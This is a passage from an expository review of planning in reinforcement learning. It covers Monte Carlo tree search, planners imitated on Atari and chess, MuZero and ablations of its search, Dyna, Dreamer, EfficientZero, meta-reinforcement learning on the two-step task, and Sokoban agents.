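A wide network can shorten this chain. It can find every pair of squares two steps apart, join those pairs to find squares four steps apart, and keep doubling to 8, 16 and 32 steps, so five rounds would cover a 30-square path. But a 20-by-20 maze has about 80,000 pairs to track, and a long enough path still needs more rounds than the network has layers for. The network must then use a method that needs less computation, such as remembering familiar mazes or heading in the general direction of the exit.

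*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) shows how large a network suffices for several standard planning problems, when the network represents objects and the relations between them. Its size is described by depth, the number of layers, and breadth, the number of objects the network must relate to each other at once.

| Problem | Breadth needed | Depth needed |
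|---|---|---|
| Gripper: a robot carries objects between rooms | fixed | fixed |
| Blocks World: clear a particular block | fixed | grows with the problem |
| Logistics: find a route for a delivery | fixed | grows with the problem |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | grows with the problem | grows with the problem |

To clear a block, an agent must first remove every block above it, starting from the top, so a taller pile takes more steps. Sokoban is harder because free space is limited and moving one box can obstruct the route for another, so the agent can't treat each box as a separate problem.

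Mao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train networks on Logistics maps with fewer than ten cities, and tested them on larger maps. A three-layer network solved every test with 10 cities, but only 30% of those with 30 cities and 23% of those with 50. A network that gained layers as the map grew, up to 11 for 50 cities, solved every test.

In Blocks World, both kinds of network always succeeded, because dropping blocks on the table eventually works. With 50 blocks, the three-layer network took 15.7 moves on average and the deeper one took 3.5. A shallow policy may therefore reach the goal, but less efficiently. The mathematical results show what size of network is sufficient for each problem, so they don't prove that a smaller one would fail. The experiments with larger maps are better evidence of a real limit.

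### How Monte Carlo tree search works

To find out how much of a planner's skill a network can learn, researchers need a good planner to copy. Many of them use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by running many simulations from the present position. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the present position, follow actions already in the tree, favouring those that have done well and those that the search has seldom tried.
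2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. Estimate how good that position is, either by simulating further play or by asking a neural network.
4. Use the result to update the average for every action along the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the action with the best average, or the one it has tried most often. A common version called UCT chooses actions during the simulations by the score

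average return + √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried the action there, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose 100 simulations have started from the current position. "Left" has an average return of 0.50 after 60 tries, "right" has 0.45 after 30, and "fire" has 0.20 after 10. Their scores are 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88, so the next simulation tries "fire", even though its average is the lowest. If that simulation returns 0, the score for "fire" drops to 0.83, and the search tries "right" next. Poor actions get fewer and fewer simulations, so the search can go deeper along the promising lines.

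In chess, a neural network usually guides the search. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, used one output of its network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a similar program and gives an example in which the network at first rates a move that wins a pawn highest. The search then finds a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate of that move, and runs more simulations of a safer move.

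The network then trains to match how often the search tried each move, so it may later assign the safer move a higher probability before any search. Better move probabilities make the next search stronger, which produces a better training target. Planning during training can therefore keep improving a policy, although a program such as AlphaZero also searches when it plays.

### Copying a planner on Atari

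In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues tried to get the benefit of search without its computation time. Their planner used the Atari emulator as a perfect model and, for most games, ran 10,000 simulations of up to 300 actions before each real action. This took seconds per action, too slow for real-time play. Their network had the same design as the 2013 DQN and took about a ten-thousandth of a second per action.

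Three networks learned to copy the planner in different ways, each using data from 800 games. The first learned to predict the planner's value for each action. The second learned only which action the planner chose. The third also learned the planner's choices, but in stages. After training on 200 of the planner's games, it played 200 games itself while the planner computed its own choice at every step. The network then trained on those choices too, and the process repeated until it had data from 800 games.

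This interleaved method addresses a common problem in imitation learning. A good planner rarely gets into trouble, so its games contain few examples of how to recover. A network trained on those games may make one mistake, reach a situation missing from its training data, and make another. When the network plays and the planner corrects it, the data include the situations that the network's mistakes lead to.

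The average scores were:

| Game | 2013 DQN | Copied choices | Copied choices, interleaved | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

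The interleaved network beat the DQN on every game except Pong, where both scored close to the maximum. It got 70% or more of the planner's score on four games, but only 53% on Breakout and 28% on Space Invaders. The network that copied values did much worse on Beam Rider and Seaquest, scoring 2,405 and 1,024. One possible reason is the problem Roderick and colleagues described, in which a network's estimates are close to the right values but rank the actions in the wrong order.

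Part of the gap between copy and planner arose because the planner had access to the emulator's full state, while the network received only the last four frames. The comparison with the DQN was also soon out of date. Although the tests weren't identical, the 2015 version of the DQN scored well above the copies on Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. It even beat the planner on Seaquest, and a planner is useful for training an agent only if it plays better than the agent could learn to by itself.

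Seaquest also shows that a network trained to copy a planner can inherit the planner's limitations. The player can earn a large reward by picking up six divers and bringing them to the surface, but this takes longer than the planner could look ahead. As a result, neither the planner nor the networks that copied it tried to rescue divers. The networks did learn shorter sequences, such as moving level with an enemy before firing at it. As with the Breakout tunnel, the network didn't need to look ahead, because the current screen was enough to determine the next move.

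### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test than most Atari games because one overlooked reply can lose the game. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used it to test how far amortised planning could go. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second each. The resulting 15.3 billion examples would have taken a single machine about 24 years to produce.

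A chess-playing transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest score. These passes don't build on each other. Like the DQN, the program compares estimated values without exploring what might follow.

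Ruoss and colleagues compared it with other programs in a tournament, using Elo ratings. A player rated 400 Elo above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, and the Stockfish that taught it | 2299 | 2711 |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero and Leela used only their value networks in the middle column and 400 simulations per move in the right-hand column. Search added between 412 and 478 points in each of the three rows, though the first row compares two different programs.

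The transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where solving a puzzle meant finding every move of the solution. Only 1.3% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it couldn't have stored the answers and must have found regularities of the kind Chapman expected. Ginsberg had used chess as an example of a task where such regularities were unlikely.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller model while keeping its total size the same. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers and 41% with four, then rose to 80% with eight and 81% with 16. It didn't improve with 32. Depth clearly helps, but adding layers alone did not keep producing a better planner.

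The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is in the grandmaster range. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, advise caution about the grandmaster label, because the same network was rated 2299 against other programs and nobody had tested such networks in slow games. The network also had some help from Stockfish in the fast games. When it was almost certain to win, many moves had nearly the same score, and it could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves if all five had winning chances above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

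Newer networks play better without search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to copy Leela's searches, using an architecture designed around the geometry of the chessboard. The transformer was rated 2374 when it chose a move in one pass, and 2466 when it compared the positions after each legal move. Even the one-pass version beat Ruoss and colleagues' network, using less than a fiftieth of the computation per move.

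The strongest chess programs still search, however, even with better networks. When Monroe and colleagues put their network into Leela's search, it raised the program's rating by more than 100 points, and Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the tournament ratings above.

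### What a copy keeps and where search still helps

Braun measured how much search adds to a single network. The network was small, with 6.3 million adjustable numbers, and had trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. These are its ratings against Stockfish with different amounts of search:

| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
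| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The network was the same throughout, so the improvement came from using it more. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's much stronger value network also gained 440 points from 400 simulations, although a stronger network might gain less at first because its choices without search are already better.

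In chess, a reactive policy is best at copying a planner's judgement of which side is winning and which few moves are worth considering. Miłosz and colleagues examined the puzzles that the Chessformer network got wrong and found that in 71% of them the winning move was its second choice out of some 30 legal moves. Even a short search might identify the better of the top two moves by checking what follows each one.

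Reactive policies copy planners less well when a position requires a long, exact sequence of moves. The same network solved about 94% of a large set of mixed puzzles, but only 77% of those that required a forced checkmate in four moves. In such positions, the right first move may look ordinary or even bad until the player has worked through the replies. A fixed number of layers should make these problems difficult, though the network may also have seen fewer examples of them. A network that plays well without search may still look ahead internally, and researchers have found evidence of this in one of Leela's networks.

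A copy can also fail to follow one plan from move to move. Jonsson and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to press a button, and a lamp beside it makes no difference. Whether the lamp is on or off, the agent's planner needlessly plans to flip the lamp's switch and then press the button. This would work if the agent carried out the whole plan, but if it takes only the first step and then plans again, it will switch the lamp on and off forever. The chess transformer had a similar problem when many moves were winning. Remembering the chosen plan would help, as would always choosing the shortest one.

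Some of these weaknesses come from training the network to imitate a search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that such a network learns how often the search tried each move, which isn't necessarily the best guide for a player who won't search. It also learns from positions that searching players reach, the problem that Guo and colleagues addressed with their interleaved method. Miłosz and colleagues therefore let the Chessformer network play against itself without search and rewarded it for winning. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 81% on the four-move checkmates and from 93.9% to 94.9% on the mixed puzzles, while its overall playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

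A version trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them, but its chess rating fell by about 260 points. The solver of a puzzle knows there is one winning move to find, while most positions in a real game have no such move and just call for a sensible one.

A network can also learn to copy the search itself instead of just its answer. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) reports that adding tree search to a language model raised its rating by about 300 points. Training the model on written records of searches also taught it to search within a single call. A language model runs its network again for each token it writes, so writing out a search gives it more sequential steps than a single pass allows.

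Like the DQN, a policy copied from the planner has difficulty when the rules or goals change, whereas the planner could use an altered emulator straight away. It can do so only because the emulator predicts every result correctly. An agent without a simulator has to learn to predict the effects of its actions before it can search, as MuZero does.

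## What does planning with a learned model add?

MuZero learns to predict the effects of its actions from the same games that train its policy. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) gave it a tree search like AlphaZero's, but not the rules of any game. It set new records on Atari, where agents that planned with learned models had previously done poorly. In later experiments, most of the benefit came from using search during training, and much less from using it during evaluation.

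### How MuZero looks ahead

MuZero has three parts, all of them neural networks:

- The encoder turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. On Atari, it takes the last 32 colour pictures and the 32 actions that led to them, and reduces about 1.2 million numbers to 9,216.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action. It predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
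- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a policy, which is a probability for each action, and a value, which is the expected discounted return from there.

If h, g and f stand for the three parts, imagining one action a₁ takes these steps:

s₀ = h(recent screens and actions)

r₁, s₁ = g(s₀, a₁)

p₁, v₁ = f(s₁)

To simulate a second action, MuZero applies g and f again, starting from s₁. It doesn't need to generate an image of the future screen. Training doesn't require the hidden state to match the screen, so the model can leave out a flickering background that doesn't affect the score.

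Before each move on Atari, MuZero runs 50 simulations, each of which adds one imagined state to the search tree. The value predicted for that state estimates the discounted rewards that would follow it. For example, suppose a simulation follows two actions with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, and ends in a state with a value of 3. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, this sequence is worth 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 3, or about 3.98. The search averages such results for each action.

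The predicted policy steers the search towards promising actions. At each imagined state, the search follows the action with the highest score, which is approximately

average return + 1.25 × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability that the policy gives the action, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all actions from that state. MuZero first rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose N is 25. An action with an average of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 19 tries scores about 0.76. Another with an average of 0.4, a probability of 0.4 and 5 tries scores about 0.82, so the search tries that one next. After the simulations, MuZero favours the action that the search tried most often.

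### What it learns from

MuZero stores its games along with the results of its searches. To train, it takes a stretch of a stored game, encodes the situation at the start, and runs the dynamics function through the next five actions it really took. At the start and after each action, it compares its predictions with what happened in the game:

- The predicted reward should match the reward it received.
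- The predicted policy should match how often the search at that point tried each action.
- The predicted value should match the discounted rewards from the next ten decisions, plus the search's estimate of what would follow.

The loss adds up the three kinds of error over all these steps, along with a penalty on large weights:

L = Σ [ error in reward + error in value + error in policy ] + c‖θ‖²

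The search therefore improves the policy network as well as the move at hand, as it does in AlphaZero's training.

### Results on Atari

After 20 billion frames on each game, or more than ten years of play, MuZero had a median human-normalised score of 2,041% over 57 games. R2D2, the model-free agent that held the previous record, had a median of 1,921% after nearly twice as much play. MuZero scored higher than R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games.

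A version called MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each game by searching stored positions again with its latest network. Trained on 200 million frames, as many as the DQN, it reached a median score of 731%. With the same number of frames, Rainbow had reached 231% and the best earlier model-free agent 431%.

Search did not solve the problem of rare rewards. MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! and did worse than random play on Skiing. Agent57 later beat the human score on all three games.

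Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the trained agent with different numbers of simulations per move. On Atari, the mean score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which means just following its policy network. In Go, by contrast, it kept improving with up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. The researchers suggested that the Atari model was less accurate than the Go model, and that the policy network had already learned much of what search could add.

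In another experiment, a similar network trained on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, with no search, learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score. MuZero searched during both training and testing, so this comparison can't show which use of search mattered.

### Switching the search on and off

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the different uses of search. MuZero uses it to compute learning targets, to choose moves while collecting training data, and to choose moves in the final test. They trained versions with some of these uses switched off on eight tasks:

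- two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Hero
- Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man with computer-generated mazes
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets
- Go on a 9 by 9 board
- three simulated bodies to control: a running cheetah, a standing humanoid and Acrobot, a jointed pendulum that the agent has to swing upright

They put the scores on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%. These are the medians over all tasks and training runs:

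| Search for learning targets | Search to collect data | Search in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The version in the first row computes its targets by looking only one step ahead, much as an agent with Q-values does, and plays by its policy network alone. Better targets and better data each added about 20 points, and together they added 44. Searching at test time added the last 10.

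Cheetah, Sokoban and Go benefited more from better training targets, and the other five tasks benefited more from better data. An agent that searches while it collects data makes better moves, so it reaches situations that its policy network alone would rarely reach, and the network can learn from them. Searching at test time usually added little, but it was crucial in Go and Acrobot.

The search did not have to be deep either. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to different depths during training and found that depth made little difference on most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, looking two steps ahead was enough to train a reasonably good policy, though deeper trees were better. This is probably because the value at the end of a short line sums up what tends to follow. Repeated updates can carry a distant reward back one short step at a time, as with the chest at the end of the corridor.

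More search sometimes lowered scores. Trained agents given 625 simulations per move had a median score 4.7 points below that of agents using their normal number. Small errors in a learned model build up over a long imagined sequence of moves, so extra search can lead the agent to choose worse moves. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator removed those errors but raised the median by only about 2 points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception. Its score more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator also provided information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

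### New mazes and unfamiliar moves

Hamrick and colleagues tested the common expectation that planning helps an agent cope with new situations. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then gave them new ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores fell sharply beyond that. Searching with an exact simulator helped more, particularly for agents that had seen few mazes, but these agents still scored far below what they could have reached by training on the new kind of maze.

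The search also relies on the learned policy and values, so an exact simulator wasn't enough on its own. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search, which tries all actions equally instead of following the policy's suggestions, performance collapsed even with the simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one that leads to the highest value. This search played much worse than the policy network did without search. The network's values are probably least reliable after moves it would rarely make, because those moves seldom appear in its training data.

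This limits the advantage that the planner had when somebody emptied the chest. That planner could follow every path to its end, so it needed only an accurate model. An agent that stops early and relies on learned values also needs those values to suit the changed situation. Hamrick and colleagues pointed out that if the agent's policy and values already suit the new situation, it is unclear whether it needs a model to cope with the change.

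"On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning" concluded that many popular test environments may not fully test whether an agent can do sophisticated reasoning, including Sokoban, which seems to demand planning. If an agent scores nearly as well without looking ahead, a high score is poor evidence that it can reason about the future. The conclusion depends partly on what the policy network does internally, since a network that looks ahead within a single pass would also score well with its search switched off.

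### Planning during training: Dyna

MuZero plans both in training and during play. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the classic method for planning only in training. A Dyna agent uses each real move to update its Q-values and improve a model. Between real moves, it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict the result, and updates its Q-values as if the result had really happened.

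In the corridor from earlier, suppose the agent has just reached the chest for the first time and raised the value of the final move to 5. An ordinary Q-learning agent has to walk the corridor again before it can update the value of the middle move. A Dyna agent can simulate the middle move, which earns nothing and leads to a place worth 5, and set its value to 4.5. It can then simulate turning right at the junction and set that value to 4.05. After one real trip, it has learned which way to turn, and from then on it only has to look up the stored values.

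A DQN could do the same by replaying its three stored moves in the right order. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides built their argument on this similarity in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). They define planning as any use of extra computation, without new data, to improve an agent's predictions or behaviour. By that definition, the DQN plans whenever it replays old moves, which it does only in training.

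They also argued that replay can be the better choice. For a move the agent has actually made, the stored record is as good as a perfect model's prediction, while a learned model may be wrong. A model that only predicts the results of single moves from situations the agent has already seen should therefore not be expected to beat replay. It can even cause the kind of runaway estimates that the DQN's designers had to guard against. The model may predict states whose values the agent never updates directly, so nothing corrects those values when they drift.

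SimPLe, a 2019 agent, learned to predict future Atari screens and trained its policy entirely on play simulated from those predictions. After about 100,000 decisions in the real games, or two hours of play, it did much better than Rainbow, which learns by replaying stored moves from real play. But Rainbow's settings were meant for 50 million decisions. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed a few of them, for example by updating the network after every decision instead of every fourth. The adjusted Rainbow beat SimPLe on 17 of 26 games, using 3.2 million replayed moves compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) describes a similar test, in which a retuned Rainbow had a median score of 20% and SimPLe 10%.

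Van Hasselt and colleagues did expect models to help in other ways. A replay memory records only moves the agent has made, whereas a model can also predict the results of other moves, though perhaps wrongly. They also thought it safer to use a flawed model for choosing the next action than for updating values. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a shortcut to a large reward. An agent that trains on this prediction will learn false values, but one that uses it to choose a move will try the shortcut and correct the model from the real result. In a small maze of four rooms, their agent learned faster when it searched one or two steps ahead before each move.

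### Learning in imagination: the Dreamer family

Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents use the model for longer stretches of imagined play. A Dreamer agent trains in a repeating cycle:

1. It plays the real game and stores what happens.
2. It trains a world model, which compresses each screen into a compact state and predicts the next state, the reward and whether the game will continue.
3. Starting from stored situations, it lets its policy play inside the model. DreamerV3, the 2023 version, imagines 15 decisions at a time, or one second of an Atari game.
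4. It adjusts the policy towards actions that led to higher predicted returns, with a learned value standing in for anything beyond the 15 decisions.

When a trained Dreamer agent plays, it updates its compact state with each new screen, and the policy turns that state into an action. The state carries information from earlier screens, so the agent has more memory than the DQN. But it doesn't imagine or compare possible futures before it moves, so all its planning happens during training. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with a single algorithm.

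Imagined experience can help a lot when real play is limited. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares agents after 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play per game. DreamerV3 had a mean score of 374%, compared with 108% for Rainbow and 25% for the DQN. ULD, a newer agent, uses learned predictions to build better features but doesn't train on imagined play. It reached 254%, so some of the benefit of a world model may come from learning better features of the screen.

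An agent can play well despite having a weak world model, a problem that *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) addresses. This may be because the policy and model train together, and real games keep correcting both. Adding search to such an agent would not necessarily enable it to deliberate.

Researchers now also use world models outside video games to train policies that act without them once training ends. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent learns household tasks described in text. It used 102,000 real steps, while a model-free agent used 150,000 and succeeded less often. The world model does require extra computing power during training.

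### Two hours of play

The retuned Rainbow made some researchers doubt that learned models could greatly reduce the real play an agent needs to learn from images. In response, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, a version of MuZero for the Atari 100k test. This test, introduced with SimPLe, allows 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play per game.

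The original MuZero did poorly under this limit, with a mean score of 56% and a median of 23%. EfficientZero reached 194% and 109%, the first time an agent had passed the human reference on both measures after so little play. It made three changes:

- It trains the model to predict the hidden state that the encoder produces from the real next screen. Rewards and values alone give the model too little to learn from in two hours.
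- It predicts the total reward over several moves instead of the reward for each one. In Pong, it is hard to tell at exactly which moment a motionless paddle will lose the point, but easy to tell that it will.
- It relies less on the rewards that followed old moves, because a weaker policy earned them, and runs a new search to estimate the rest.

Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn. Removing the extra model training lowered the mean from 194% to 88%, and removing either of the other two changes lowered it to just under 150%. All these versions searched before each move, so search was of limited use without a good model and good learning targets.

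The table shows Atari 100k scores for MuZero and some of the strongest later agents. The scores come from several papers, and DreamerV3's scores differ between versions of its results.

| Agent | Uses a world model | Searches before each move | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | 56% | 23% |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Yes | No | 112–125% | 49% |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Yes | No | 146% | 37% |
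| DyMoDreamer (2025) | Yes | No | 157% | 71% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Yes | Yes | 194% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | No | No | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Yes | Yes | 243% | 129% |

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved the search and used it to estimate the values of old positions more accurately. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. EfficientZero V2's advantage over other agents narrowed when they all had more data.

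BBF comes close to EfficientZero V2 without a model or a search. In the scores that Wang and colleagues list, EfficientZero V2 did better on 16 of the 26 games and BBF on 10. On Freeway, BBF averaged about 25 road crossings per game and EfficientZero V2 averaged 0. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that an untrained agent making random moves will almost never get across, so it has no reward to learn from.

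Agents that learn from imagined play are still improving. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained world models to predict events, such as sudden changes in part of the picture, as well as whole screens. This improved the original agents by 10% to 45% across several benchmarks, and by 55% on Breakout. Their policy learns entirely from imagined play.

DIAMOND generates detailed future screens by starting with random noise and gradually removing it, which takes a lot of computation. Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *JEDI* that DIAMOND needs 98 hours on a powerful graphics processor to learn one game from less than two hours of play. JEDI applies the same method to compact states and takes 38 hours. Its scores are competitive with DIAMOND's, although Lim and colleagues reported the score from the better of two settings for each game.

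Model-free agents have also improved. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) combines BBF with an ensemble method, raising BBF's score from 1,092 to 1,205 on Alien and from 214 to 292 on Amidar. EfficientZero V2 had scored 1,558 on Alien and 185 on Amidar. These results cover only two games and come from separate tests, but they fit the wider pattern that neither planning nor model-free learning wins on every game.

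### How much comes from deliberating while acting?

The ablations by Hamrick and colleagues give the most direct estimate. Going from one-step learning to the full MuZero raised the median score by 53 points, and 44 of those points, about four-fifths, remained when the trained agent played without search. Only two of the eight tasks were Atari games, but search at test time was not crucial in either. Together with MuZero's good play with a single simulation, this suggests that on Atari most of the gain comes from better training and only a small part from deliberation while the trained agent plays.

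Searching while acting mattered more during training than afterward. When the agent collected its training data without search, the policy network's score fell from 90.3% to 68.5%. A policy trained on data collected with search could do without most of the search afterward.

The estimate applies to agents with plenty of training. With only two hours of play, the policy network has had less time to learn from the search results, so searching before each move might matter more. The leading scores on Atari 100k don't show whether it does, because EfficientZero V2 and BBF differ in many ways besides search.

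The benefit of planning also depends on the quality of the model. Guo and colleagues' planner used the Atari emulator itself as a perfect model, and it scored more than three times as much on Space Invaders as the networks trained to imitate it. Planning can therefore add a lot on some Atari games, but the learned models tested so far have captured only part of that benefit.

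## Can reward alone teach a network to behave like a planner?

MuZero's policy network kept most of the benefit of planning when it played without search. Perhaps a network can look ahead to some extent without a world model or a search procedure. Researchers at DeepMind tested this by training networks on reward alone, in tasks where a planner should behave differently from an agent that acts by habit.

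### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to test whether people and animals choose by habit or by using a model of the task. In a simple version, the left door usually leads to a red room and the right door to a blue one, but one time in five a door leads to the other room. One room gives a reward much more often than the other, and from time to time the rooms' reward rates swap.

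The most informative trials are those on which a door leads to the unusual room. Suppose a player takes the left door, ends up in the blue room and gets a reward. A player acting by habit will take the left door again, because reward followed that choice. A player with a model will switch to the right door, because it usually leads to the blue room. Researchers therefore measure how often a player chooses the same door again. For a habitual player, this depends only on whether the last trial was rewarded, while for a planner it also depends on whether the door led to its usual room.

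In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) gave this task to a recurrent network, which has a memory. They trained it with a standard model-free method and gave it its previous action and reward as inputs. They then froze its weights for the test, so it could keep track of the better room only through its changing activity. Its choices to switch or stay followed the model-based pattern, as rats' choices do.

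*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes an earlier version of the experiment. Each door led to its usual room 75% of the time. One room gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. The better door therefore led to a reward on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, of trials, and the worse door on 30%. When the researchers stopped including rewards in the network's input, it did no better than chance.

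This effect is called meta-reinforcement learning. Slow changes to the weights over many rounds of training produce a network that can adapt within a few trials without changing its weights. This is an advance on the DQN, which needs further training to adjust to a new payoff, but it does not by itself show that the network plans.

### Habits that pass the test

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown that an agent can pass the test without looking ahead. Their simplest example amounts to four rules:

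- after a reward in the red room, go left
- after a reward in the blue room, go right
- after no reward in the red room, go right
- after no reward in the blue room, go left

A model-free agent can learn these rules by treating the last result as part of the current situation. If it goes left, lands in the blue room and gets a reward, it will go right next time, as a planner would, but without predicting where the right door leads.

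A more sophisticated agent keeps a running estimate of which room is currently giving rewards and has one fixed response for each possibility. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, this agent got rewards about as often as a planner, which got one on 65% of trials. A standard model-free agent got one on 59%. The more sophisticated agent resembles the agent at the junction that can see whether the chest is full, except that it has to infer the room's state from recent results.

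The four rules are easy to detect because they depend only on the last trial. Wang and colleagues found that their network's choices also depended on earlier trials, so it was not following any of the four. The agent with a running estimate is much harder to distinguish from a planner because it also takes earlier trials into account. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the exact probability of each choice with the probability expected under each strategy.

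Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, made this comparison for networks they had trained on the task. The networks' choice probabilities matched the running-estimate strategy but not the model-based one, and with more training their activity moved closer to the running-estimate strategy. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They plotted how much each result shifted a network's preference between the two actions against how strong that preference already was. Apart from small deviations, the plots resembled those of an agent inferring which state was better, not those of a model-based learner.

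The 2018 result is therefore weak evidence of planning. The network had learned to infer a hidden fact and respond to it, which requires memory but not comparing possible futures. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a harder version of the task that also occasionally swaps where the doors lead, so that left starts to lead to the blue room. A fixed rule linking the rewarded room to a door then fails, but a planner can update its model and continue to work.

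Whether training on reward favours planning also depends on how much extra reward planning brings. Akam and colleagues found that in the original version of the task, which involved more chance, a planner and a simple model-free agent both got a reward on about 56% of trials, so training on reward could hardly favour planning there.

### Sokoban

An agent gains much more from looking ahead in Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A box in a narrow passage can also block the route to the others. One careless push can make a level impossible long before the player runs out of moves that look useful. Sokoban therefore violates Kirsh's condition that a reactive agent's mistakes must be reversible.

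Sokoban with boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves all such puzzles efficiently. Guez and colleagues used small levels, with four boxes on a 10 by 10 board, so this result does not prove that their levels require search. They trained their agents on 900,000 levels and tested them on others. An agent gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

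Their main network is called a DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. It keeps a set of numbers in memory for each region of the board. Each layer updates these numbers using the current picture and the memory of the region and its neighbours. It also receives a summary of the whole board, so that distant information can travel faster. The DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs through all three of them three times before each move. If s is the memory, i is the processed picture and f is one run through the layers, the update for one move is

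s_new = f(f(f(s_old, i), i), i)

The network's memory carries over from one move to the next, so a calculation can continue across moves. However, the network has no component designed to predict the next screen or represent a tree of moves.

The training method doesn't ask for predictions of future screens either. The network gives a probability π(a) for each move a, and an estimate v of the return it expects. If g is the return that followed, training changes the weights in the direction

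(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

The second part is the direction that makes the chosen move more likely. If the network expected a return of 6, training makes the move more likely after a return of 9 and less likely after a return of 3.

### How well the networks did

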